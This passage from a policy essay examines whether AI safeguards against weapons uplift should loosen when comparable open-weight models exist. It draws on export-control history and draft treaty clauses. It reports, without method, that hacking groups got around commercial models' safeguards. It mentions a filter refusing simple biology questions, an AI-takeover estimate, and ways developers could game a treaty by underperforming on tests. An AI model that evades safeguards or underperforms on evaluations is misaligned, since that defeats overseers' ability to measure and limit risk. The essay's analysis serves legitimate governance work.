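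This reply assumes that switching models is easy, whereas one of the main objections to the substitution argument is that switching may be hard. Someone who worries that strict filters will drive attackers to an open-weight model cannot also argue that attackers won't bother to switch, and must accept that weak filters on one closed model do little additional harm when an equally good open-weight model exists.

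Legitimate users may switch as well. Semafor reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Fable sent even simple biology questions to a less powerful model, which gives biologists a reason to use another developer's model. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's models, mentioned earlier, is another example. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. This is a good argument for giving vetted defenders better access, but it doesn't require giving everyone the same access.

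### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the total harm from dangerous open-weight models against their benefits. He considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and compared a world where such models have open weights with one where they are all closed and well guarded. He estimated that open release would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a very deadly pandemic.

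Greenblatt put the COVID-19 death toll at around 30 million and thought that these models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt expected a few extreme events to account for much of the harm, which could explain the gap, but he did not show the full calculation. He stressed that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many people who are at least slightly competent would attempt an attack. He also thought that a few well-publicised attacks could inspire many more.

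He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or very roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of the world's economic output. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, since most people could use the same model through a company's service. On this basis, open release would do more harm than good.

Greenblatt still concluded that the benefits of open-weight models probably outweigh the harms, because he is much more worried about humans losing control of advanced AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity. He thought open-weight models would reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the leading companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

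Twenty percent of a world population of 8 billion is 1.6 billion deaths. To make up for each year of 100,000 deaths, open-weight models would have to reduce the 1.6 billion by only one part in 16,000. If Greenblatt is right about the size of the danger, the main question is whether open weights reduce it at all. He acknowledged that they might also increase it, for instance by helping outside researchers make AI more capable. If the danger is a thousand times smaller, open weights would have to reduce it by about 6 percent for each year of deaths, which is much harder to believe.

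One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, the world could get most of the research benefit from models that are not yet dangerous. Greenblatt agreed that this was quite uncertain. He did not recommend campaigning for open release, but thought people mainly worried about a takeover should not campaign against it at this level of capability. He expected open release to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new biological weapons.

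His estimate covers the release of dangerous open-weight models in general, not the added harm from releasing one more. If the substitution argument holds, most of the 100,000 deaths a year result from the first such model and hardly any from the second. But the second also brings much less benefit, because researchers can already study the first. A developer therefore can't use substitution to dismiss its model's harm while claiming the full research benefit.

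### What attackers actually choose

Recent evidence suggests that many hackers still use closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that the four groups CrowdStrike studied, active between May and August 2026, largely used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. All four found ways around the models' safeguards. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in Cisco's study also used mostly closed models. Google found that an underground service relied on commercial models, though it was advertised as an independent one.

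If attackers prefer closed models when equally useful open-weight ones exist, weakening a closed model's safeguards can increase harm, and the substitution argument fails. But attackers may have chosen closed models because they were better. If so, the argument could start to hold as open-weight models catch up.

The evidence also probably exaggerates attackers' preference for closed models. Cisco's logs came from tools for cloud-based AI, and Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, notes that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models to avoid this monitoring. CrowdStrike could identify both kinds of model, but only because the four groups had left their servers open to anyone. More careful groups might choose differently.

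Companies could get better evidence by tracking attackers after banning them. Anthropic already shares intelligence with some industry partners, and a wider group of companies and incident investigators could record whether the same attackers return, which model they use next, and how well they do. The substitution argument would be largely right for that kind of attack if nearly all of them soon did equally well with an open-weight model, and wrong if many gave up or became less successful.

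In biology, where real attempts are rare, researchers could run a trial with a harmless task and let participants choose their own tools. One group could use any existing model, while another could also use a new model that is better known but has equal test scores. If the second group succeeded more often, the new model would have helped, perhaps because more participants knew about it, found it easier to use or combined it with other models. But a trial with a fixed number of participants could not show whether releasing the model would lead more people to attempt an attack.

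Researchers would have to compare the number of attacks before and after real releases to detect that effect. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats GLM-5.3 as such a test. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of increased harm and concluded that an open-weight Mythos would have been "more or less fine". A wave of serious software vulnerabilities then became public in October 2026. Lambert still largely holds his view but is nervous about it. A rise in disclosed vulnerabilities can also mean that defenders are finding more of them, so researchers would need to count successful attacks and identify which models were used.

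GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect test of substitution, because only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview at first. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of its kind that many attackers could use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, is a better test, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had scored slightly higher on Moonshot's hacking test. If substitution holds, K3.1 Pro should have caused little or no increase in successful attacks.

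## How arms and export agreements have handled rising technology

Long before AI, exporters made the substitution argument to governments, saying that refusing to sell a computer achieved nothing if the buyer could get a similar one elsewhere. Governments accepted this argument in some export rules and raised the limits as more capable products came onto the market. Some arms agreements instead set fixed numerical limits or banned certain purposes.

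### Foreign availability in export law

In 1969 the US Congress first recommended taking the foreign availability of controlled goods into account, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The current procedure is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. It applies to goods, software and technology that the US controls for national security reasons. An exporter can use it to challenge a control or a refused licence by showing that a foreign alternative meets four criteria:

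- The country in question can actually obtain it.
- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- Its quality is comparable, including in any respect that matters to the purpose of the control.
- There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective.

The Secretary of Commerce decides within four months, using the bureau's assessment and advice from the Departments of Defense and State. Exporters can submit evidence such as sales receipts, shipping documents, product samples and eyewitness reports, and they usually need several kinds for each criterion. If the alternative meets all four criteria, the secretary removes the control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason not to.

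The president can override this result for six months. While the override lasts, the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the alternative to try to end the supply. The president can extend the override by up to twelve months if the talks are progressing. If they fail, the control ends.

Two other provisions deal with weaknesses of moving baselines described earlier. The first counts only foreign sources, so the United States can't cite its own exports as a reason to export more. A company might similarly have to leave its own earlier models out of a baseline. The second bars the secretary from approving a series of small sales that together would defeat the control.

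The procedure would work less well for AI because copying a model costs almost nothing. A foreign factory that makes ten machines a year may not supply enough to defeat a control, but anyone can download a copy of an open-weight model. Negotiations could stop a foreign developer from publishing its next model, but they could not withdraw copies of models it had already released. Timing is also a problem, since a four-month assessment would take about as long as the shortest lag UK AISI measured between closed and open-weight models.

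Foreign availability is also a criterion in the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the criteria compiled in Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), members deciding whether to control a dual-use item first consider how important it is to military capabilities. They then consider its availability outside the member countries, whether they can control its export effectively and specify it clearly, and whether another agreement already covers it. The criteria include no threshold for availability. Members decide by consensus, and each applies the resulting list through its own laws.

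Under this criterion, whether a technology counts as available depends on which countries are members. China is not among the members listed on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, so a Chinese open-weight model would count as available from outside the membership. If China were a member, the same model would not count, even though anyone could still download it.

### The rising limit on computers

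The clearest example of a limit that followed the market is the American limit on exports of powerful computers, which can help to design nuclear weapons and simulate their explosions. It was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The figures below come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996 onward, the figures apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

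| Date | Licence needed above | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a high performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and more uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | A study expected such machines to be uncontrollable by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid change in the industry |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | A 26,000 MTOPS machine expected in early 2001 |
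| January 2001 | 85,000 | The president saw no meaningful standard for control |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A new chip, used in servers of about 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Much of this rise was unavoidable, because by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS and would have needed a licence under the 1992 limit.

But the executive branch often had weak evidence for the new levels. In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the 1996 increase. The executive branch had relied on a Stanford University study that concluded computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and uncontrollable. GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis in the study to support this conclusion.

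GAO also found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market and had to obey American export rules. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls. GAO concluded that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China, Russia and similar countries from foreign sources without restrictions. The increase might therefore have failed the formal test of foreign availability, but the president did not have to apply that test.

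The Stanford study's reasoning was also partly circular. It assumed that a computer became uncontrollable after American companies had sold it openly for two years, because sellers lost track of old machines as buyers replaced them. Each round of American exports would therefore justify the next. Japan, the main foreign competitor, had even objected when the United States raised the limit in their bilateral agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

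Later increases relied on forecasts. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in a report on foreign availability, every potential military use at the new level, and the effect on national security. The August 2000 limit was just above the speed of a computer that the industry expected to sell widely a few months later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) compared the president's report with a government-sponsored study that had identified 172 military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report covered only 22 uses, although 47 of the 172 had run on machines between the old and new limits for civilian buyers. OpenAI's competitor clause is stricter in one respect, because OpenAI must confirm that a rival has acted rather than rely on a forecast.

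#### Gains and losses

The higher limits greatly reduced paperwork. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and American companies could compete for more sales. But the commercial benefit in China was small for a long time. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, China bought only about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components in 2004.

The increase reduced government oversight. Exporters now had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was difficult in China, where many state-owned companies had close ties to the army. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. One American computer was found at a Chinese military research institute and returned to the United States. The Department of Energy did not finish its study of how such computers could help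 nuclear programmes until June 1998, two and a half years after the increase. It concluded that they could help China most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. Neither these cases nor the study establishes how much any weapons programme gained.

A lower limit might not have prevented these gains either, because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. By 2000, clusters of ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and GAO judged the system of licensing individual machines ineffective. But clusters were harder to operate than to build, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) warned that raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS would let countries of concern buy machines they had difficulty making themselves. A cluster could match a single machine's theoretical speed and still be less useful, just as two AI models with equal benchmark scores may not help an attacker equally.

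In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a better measure and set the limit at 0.75 "weighted teraflops". Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers it had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not adequately documented why they chose this level. They had relied partly on a public ranking of supercomputers that used self-reported data. The Department of Defense replied that checking every military use was impractical because the technology changed so quickly. That objection is fair for a detailed review of every new machine, and it would also apply to an AI regulator who had to reassess uplift whenever a competitor released a model.

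Officials had some advantages with computers that they would lack with AI. They could calculate a machine's theoretical speed from its design, and they could sometimes visit the buyer to check whether the machine was still there. The visits did not show how the buyer used it, and China allowed none until 1998. Nobody can do even that limited check on every copy of an open-weight model.

### Encryption keys

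Encryption software is more like an AI model because people can copy it and send it over the internet. The US government restricted its export because strong encryption could hide the messages of terrorists and hostile states from American agencies. It limited the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, in exported software. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

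Before 1996, encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits was on the US list of military goods, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The government then allowed 56-bit exports by companies that planned to add a way of recovering the key. In December 1998 it allowed 56-bit products for any user outside a few sanctioned countries, and 128-bit products for banks, medical organisations and online merchants in 46 countries. From January 2000, companies could sell products of any key length to almost any non-government buyer after a technical review. The Wassenaar members had meanwhile agreed to stop controlling products with keys up to 56 bits, or 64 bits for mass-market products.

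Officials loosened these controls even though the law did not require them to consider foreign competition. In 1996 President Clinton declared that encryption exports could harm the United States "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He exempted encryption from the foreign availability procedure, and the exemption is still in the regulations.

Foreign products still influenced policy. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that more countries were developing encryption products. The Bureau of Export Administration described the number of countries able to make highly sophisticated products as "small" in its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) and "growing" in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), which presented the new rules as a response to the international market. A rule that excludes other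 suppliers from the test may therefore last only as long as the government will accept the commercial cost.

Looser export limits on encryption gave companies larger markets and gave people outside the United States better protection for payments and private messages. People needed stronger encryption because campaigners had built a machine in 1998 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. Intelligence agencies and police, however, lost access to some communications. The old limits were still causing harm in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak encryption that companies had once built for export.

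The comparison with AI fails mainly because encryption mostly protects its users, so wider access also made many people safer. A model that helps novices make a pathogen gives their potential victims no similar protection. Key length was also easy to check, but measuring a model's uplift takes trials or uncertain estimates. The two technologies are more alike in how hard they are to control once published. The bureau acknowledged in 2001 that controls on proprietary encryption were easier to enforce than those on open-source encryption.

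### China's draft exemption

China's draft export controls, published in October 2026, are a current example of a rule that follows availability. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. The draft would ban exports of some technologies, such as the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and require approval for others.

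AsiaOne reported in October that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, so the first release of a restricted technology would apparently still need approval, but later exports of it would not. Requiring approval before the first release makes sense because nobody can undo an open release. But the exemption also means that one mistaken approval, or one foreign developer's decision to publish, could remove the restriction for everyone.

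The exemption is broader than California's exclusion for public information, which doesn't count what people can get from other foundation models as public. It also seems to require less evidence than the American procedure, because a public release makes questions of quantity and delivery mostly irrelevant. An official would still have to judge whether the public technology was the same as what a company wanted to export. If a public model were slightly weaker than the company's, the company could claim that its own model used the same published methods.

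The draft also leaves some digital services outside its controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). This makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology in China, because a foreign user of a chatbot never receives the model itself. The controls would do less to prevent weapons uplift, because an attacker could get dangerous help through the chatbot. The draft is therefore a precedent for exempting public technology, but not for measuring what a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

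### The missile regime's fixed figures

 

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Five hundred kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres was the distance that would matter strategically in a small region. Neither figure depends on what other countries sell, so North Korea's missile exports did not raise the limits.

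The figures apply to what a missile could do, however its seller configures it. If a missile carries 600 kilograms for 250 kilometres but could carry 500 kilograms for 300, the limit applies to it. OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it tested gpt-oss after retraining it as an attacker might.

The limit has held for almost 40 years, but exporters can design products to stay just below it. Russia, a member, advertises an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. Several countries also built missiles far above the limit despite the regime. In 1993, as members became more concerned about chemical and biological warheads, which can be lighter, they tightened the rules instead of adjusting them to what was already on the market.

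The United States eventually reinterpreted the Missile Technology Control Regime to take account of what other countries were selling. China, which is not a member, was selling armed drones to countries that the United States had refused. In 2020 the US government announced that it would treat large drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to a less restricted category, arguing that the old standard gave an advantage to countries outside the regime. The regime's thresholds of 300 kilometres for range and 500 kilograms for payload did not change, but they no longer had the same effect on American exports.

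A fixed limit can slow the spread of missiles even when some suppliers ignore it, because every missile needs materials, a factory and skilled workers. But one supplier that publishes an AI model over the limit can serve every attacker at once. Governments can also observe other countries' missile test flights, whereas a developer can test a model in private.

### Bans on a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not set a level of technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers all toxic chemicals except those intended for permitted purposes, provided their types and quantities suit those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose-based test a general-purpose criterion.

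A ban on a purpose needs no comparison baseline because the offence is the same whatever tools are available. Someone who grows a pathogen to kill people breaks the ban whether the method comes from a 1970s textbook or a new AI model. A limit on a tool, however, mostly restricts people with peaceful aims, so the regulator must decide how much danger justifies it and consider what attackers could do without the tool.

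The criterion also covers inventions its drafters did not foresee. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The criterion already banned their use as weapons, and members added them to the lists the following year mainly so that declaration and inspection rules would apply.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many countries joined on condition that they could retaliate if an enemy used them first. Their commitment therefore depended on other countries' behaviour, and they kept stockpiles so that they could retaliate. The later Chemical Weapons Convention applies "under any circumstances", so a government cannot justify a stockpile by pointing to its neighbour's.

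A ban that depends on the user's purpose is hard to verify. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Chemical weapons inspectors have more evidence to check, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain plants and chemicals above fixed quantities. A tonne of nerve agent is also strong evidence of its owner's purpose. An AI model has no equivalent quantity that would indicate purpose, because the same file can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

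These conventions are therefore most useful against people who make weapons. They set no limit on how capable a general-purpose model can be if its developer has peaceful aims, so a treaty on AI would still need a threshold for models.

### The rail principle

A relative rule can avoid allowing more risk over time. The European rail principle GAMAB, mentioned earlier, requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as the existing one, so it allows no increase like the *d* in a marginal threshold. If a new system is safer and regulators use it as the next reference, the limit on risk falls.

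This works only while regulators control which systems count as the reference. An AI version would therefore have to exclude from the reference any models whose developers had not complied with the rule.

Even then, the rule would control the risk of each system rather than the total risk, so running twice as many equally safe trains may lead to twice as many accidents.

Better brakes and signals make trains safer, so the rail principle rarely prevents improvement. The most important difference with AI is that greater capability tends to make a model more useful to attackers as well as to everyone else. If a rule allowed no increase in help to attackers, a developer could release a more capable model only if its safeguards kept that help at the old level. That may be possible for a closed model, but it is much harder for an open-weight one.

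## What a treaty threshold would have to say

The weapons conventions define what they ban by its purpose, and the missile regime uses fixed figures, so neither depends on what outsiders sell. Proposals for an international agreement on AI mostly use the same kind of rule, but their weapons provisions are short and leave open how much help is too much.

### The wording of existing proposals

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The signatories urge governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. As of early December, governments do not appear to have done so.

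The campaign offers examples of red lines but doesn't endorse particular ones. One example would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". It doesn't specify a comparison baseline or a minimum amount of help. Read literally, it could cover a chatbot that explains basic microbiology, so negotiators would have to add a minimum and a way to measure it.

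The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China, the United States and other countries. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". It does not specify what the increase should be measured against. Many current models might cross this line if compared with the tools of 2021, but very few might if compared with one another. Chinese and international scientists called for red lines again in Shanghai in 2025, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on AI safety in China.

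The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries. One proposal would forbid AI systems from giving any information that can help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is stricter than California's law because it does not exclude information that anyone can find in a textbook. Several participants preferred to ask international courts to apply the existing weapons conventions to AI, since a new treaty might be weaker. But those conventions contain no capability threshold, so the judges would have to set one.

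The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It aims to prevent AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and none of its 15 articles covers AI that helps people make weapons. States would monitor training runs that use more than 10²² operations and prohibit those that use more than 10²⁴, regardless of what other models existed. An earlier draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, also limits the computing used in training.

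Progress in AI would usually be a reason to lower the computing cap in MIRI's draft treaty, whereas it raises the limit under a marginal threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach a given capability, so an unchanged cap would permit increasingly dangerous models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a technical body would update the thresholds to keep up, and that its director could make emergency changes that stand for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval.

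### Four clauses and one dispute

The four clauses below are specific enough to test on a dispute about uplift. The first three begin with "Each Party shall require the listed safeguards on any model that a developer in its territory offers to others, if..." A Party is a state that has joined the treaty, and the listed safeguards include a ban on publishing the model's weights.

- Absolute clause: "...novices using the model without safeguards, plus ordinary tools but no other AI, would have more than a 6 percent chance of making a listed weapon."
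- Fixed-date clause: "...the model without safeguards would raise that chance more than 2 percentage points above what the best tools of 2023 gave."
- Marginal clause: "...the model without safeguards would raise that chance more than 2 percentage points above what the best other tools give on the day of assessment."
- Exception clause: the absolute clause, plus "The Parties may jointly permit weaker safeguards for up to six months, if the technical body finds that this would not increase expected attacks by more than the amount in the annex."

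Suppose a company in state X finishes a model that, without safeguards, would give novices an 8 percent chance of success. The best tools of 2023 gave them 2 percent, and the best other tools now available give them 3 percent. With its safeguards on, the model adds nothing to the tools now available, so X clears it for release in that form. Eight months later, a company in a state outside the treaty publishes an open-weight model that gives novices 9 percent. X then wants to let its company drop the safeguards.

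| Clause | When X clears the model | Eight months later | Can X drop the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 8%, above the limit of 6% | Still 8% | No |
| Fixed-date | Adds 6 points | Still adds 6 points | No |
| Marginal | Adds 5 points | Adds 0 points | Yes, immediately |
| Exception | 8%, above the limit of 6% | Still 8% | Only if the other Parties agree |

Dropping the safeguards could still do harm. Suppose 20 teams want to make a weapon, and 15 use the open-weight model while five keep using X's model because they know it better. With X's safeguards on, the expected number of successful attacks is 15 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.03 = 1.5. Without them, it is 15 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.08 = 1.75. X's request depends on this calculation under the exception clause, whereas the marginal clause lets X act without anyone having made it.

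### Who sets the baseline

The absolute clause has no comparison baseline, but somebody must still choose the 6 percent figure. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics from decisions about where to set red lines. A treaty can at least have governments choose the limit and technical staff measure models against it. MIRI's draft only partly separates these roles, because members of the governing council (at first the United States and China) could veto the technical body's decisions.

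For the fixed-date clause, the Parties would need to agree on an estimate for 2023 only once. They could appoint a panel of experts and write its figure into an annex. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a check on this kind of expert review, in which a cybersecurity expert was asked to estimate twelve probabilities and was given deliberately falsified figures and reasoning for three of them. A treaty body could do the same to find out whether its experts examine figures or simply approve them.

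The fixed-date clause in effect sets a limit of 4 percent, but its indirect wording may help the negotiators. Governments might agree that AI should add little to the dangers of 2023, even though none of them would sign a text that openly accepts a 4 percent chance of a successful attack.

The marginal clause needs a new baseline whenever someone releases a better model. If each state chose its own baseline, each would pick the one that made its company's model look least harmful. If the technical body chose, it would have to rank the world's models by how much they help weapon-makers and announce each new leader, and attackers would then know which model to use. It could keep the ranking secret, as MIRI proposes for the details of its own model tests. But then states would have to accept a limit they could not check, and companies would not know in advance whether their models exceeded it.

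The marginal clause must also specify which closed models count. A government's secret model should not raise the baseline, because attackers can't use it. If it did, X could cite intelligence about a rival's programme that inspectors could not confirm. A commercial closed model should count only for the help that attackers can get despite its safeguards.

Other people's secret models don't affect the absolute and fixed-date clauses, but X's own secret models might fall outside them, because all four clauses cover only models that a developer offers to others. A company could keep a far more dangerous model for internal use with poor security, and a thief could take it. The treaty would need a separate duty to protect such models. MIRI's draft avoids this gap because its limits apply to training, whether or not the developer releases the model.

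### What an inspector would need

To apply the absolute clause, an inspector needs the test results, access to the model with its safeguards off, and proof that the public version runs with them on. The inspector could get all of this on the developer's premises. MIRI suggests something similar for training data, which inspectors would review in person at a secure site. Dong wants scientists to develop checks that reveal neither a model's weights nor trade secrets.

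The fixed-date clause also requires a trustworthy record of how people performed with the old tools. Participants at The Future Society's meeting favoured cryptographic commitments, which make any later change to a digital file detectable. The Parties could use them for the test questions, the old results and any surviving models from 2023.

An inspector applying the marginal clause would need to test the best alternatives as well. The inspector could download open-weight models but would have no right to enter a company in a state outside the treaty. If that company's closed model might be the best alternative, the baseline would depend on public tests and intelligence reports. Comparing closely matched models would also require trials with thousands of participants.

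The exception clause requires all of this evidence, plus evidence about which models attackers use and whether they switch. But the technical body needs it only when a state applies for an exception, and the treaty can make the applicant supply it. IDAIS likewise placed the burden of proof on developers for red lines in general.

Findings under the absolute and fixed-date clauses hold until new tools or retraining make the model more useful. The EU code requires a safety margin to allow for such improvements, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers often leave it out. A treaty with a limit of 6 percent could require safeguards once a model reaches 4 percent. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed "early-warning thresholds" for a similar purpose. A developer whose model exceeded one would have to submit a detailed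 argument that the model was safe, and automated checks would monitor whether the argument's assumptions still held.

In the example, the marginal finding against X's model holds for eight months, and open-weight models have recently caught up in less time. The finding could easily expire before governments resolved a dispute over it.

### Releasing a model to end everyone's obligations

Under the marginal clause, a single release can exempt every Party from requiring safeguards on some models. After the 9 percent model appears, no Party has to require them on any model up to 11 percent. The outside company in the example acted for its own reasons, but a state could arrange such a release. It could fund a developer abroad, let one of its own companies relocate, or make little effort to prevent a leak. The state could keep its best model closed, since a 9 percent open-weight model is enough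 to exempt an 11 percent closed one.

A state that did this would also arm terrorists who might attack its own people, which is a strong deterrent when the weapons are biological. Unplanned releases are probably the greater danger because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

Negotiators could exclude from the baseline any model that a Party's government or companies had released, funded or failed to protect. A similar rule in American export law counts only foreign sources. The origin of an AI model is harder to prove, because a developer can train on another company's outputs without permission.

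They could go further and exclude every model that lacks the treaty's safeguards. The outside company's model would then not count, the baseline would stay at 3 percent, and X would have to keep its safeguards. But the baseline would no longer reflect what attackers can use, which was the main reason for letting it move. Models that complied with the treaty could still raise the limit by up to 2 points at a time.

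An outside release changes nothing under the absolute clause, so a state would have to cheat in other ways. Its testers could make little effort to bring out a model's full abilities. A company could also divide a dangerous ability between two products that each give novices 5.9 percent but together give 9 percent. Both would pass, because the clause assumes novices use no other AI. Inspectors should test a company's products together as well as separately.

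*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal based on bank regulation, recommends standard tables, dual disclosure and third-party audit rights to stop companies from gaming its measures. In a weapons treaty, a standard table could set how testers convert scores into chances of success. Under dual disclosure, a developer could report results from both its own method and a standard one, so that a suspiciously low figure would stand out.

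Governments could weaken the fixed-date clause by moving its date forward, for instance at review conferences like the ones in MIRI's draft, which would take place every three years.

Under the exception clause, a strategic release only gives X a reason to apply for an exception. The treaty could bar a Party from relying on a release it helped bring about. The Parties might still trade approvals, or refuse one to hold back a competitor.

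### Rules that outsiders ignore

X could object that, under the absolute clause, its companies and their customers bear the burden of safeguards while attackers use the outside company's model. If the safeguards prevent very little, X may leave the treaty, and then its most dangerous models would have no limit. The Frontier Model Forum similarly worries that companies might be unable to sustain fixed standards without industry-wide or international ones.

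A treaty would supply those standards for its members, so only outsiders would still pose the problem. The Parties could pressure outsiders without weakening their own safeguards. MIRI's draft would deny outsiders the chips needed to develop advanced AI and require members to give 12 months' notice before leaving. Chip controls could slow the next dangerous open-weight model but would not affect copies already in circulation.

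The exception clause gives X another way to respond, but approval may never come if every Party must agree. The clause could also fail if approval is easy to get, because the Parties may then renew the exception every six months indefinitely.

An expiry date still has some value, since each renewal forces governments to publicly acknowledge that the danger remains. Governments could also attach conditions. Some risk managers use a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if equal or greater reductions in risk elsewhere offset it. For example, X might have to pay for screening of DNA orders and show that the screening prevents at least as many attacks as the weaker safeguards would allow.

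### Dividing the work

A treaty could use absolute thresholds to decide which models to prohibit and which safeguards to require, and use marginal analysis to set priorities and to check whether a restriction still does any good. A mistake in the marginal analysis would then usually do less damage.

Suppose inspectors can run only one full trial this year. One closed model appears to give novices 12 percent uplift and another 7 percent, while the best open-weight model gives 6 percent. Both closed models exceed the absolute limit and need safeguards. The inspectors should test the first model's safeguards, because if those failed, attackers would get much more help than the open-weight model already gives them. If the inspectors choose wrongly, they can test the other model next year, and both developers' obligations continue in the meantime.

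Marginal analysis can also help the Parties decide where to spend money. In the dispute over X's model, keeping the safeguards prevents 0.25 attacks on average. If DNA screening halved every team's chance of success, it would prevent another 0.75. The Parties would then have good reason to put most of their new money into screening, but this would not be a reason to drop the safeguards.

It can also help with decisions about individual safeguards. A filter that blocks many harmless biology questions might no longer be justified once an open-weight model answers them. Monitoring might remain worthwhile because it can identify attackers who still use the closed model.

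This arrangement risks bringing back the marginal threshold unofficially. If the technical body reports that a restriction no longer prevents anything, X may treat the report as permission to ignore the restriction. The treaty should therefore give such a report no legal effect until the Parties act on it. But governments might also leave the report unread and keep a useless restriction for years. A deadline would help. For instance, the treaty could require a vote within 90 days, with the restriction continuing unless the Parties agree to change it.

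### Biological and cyber provisions

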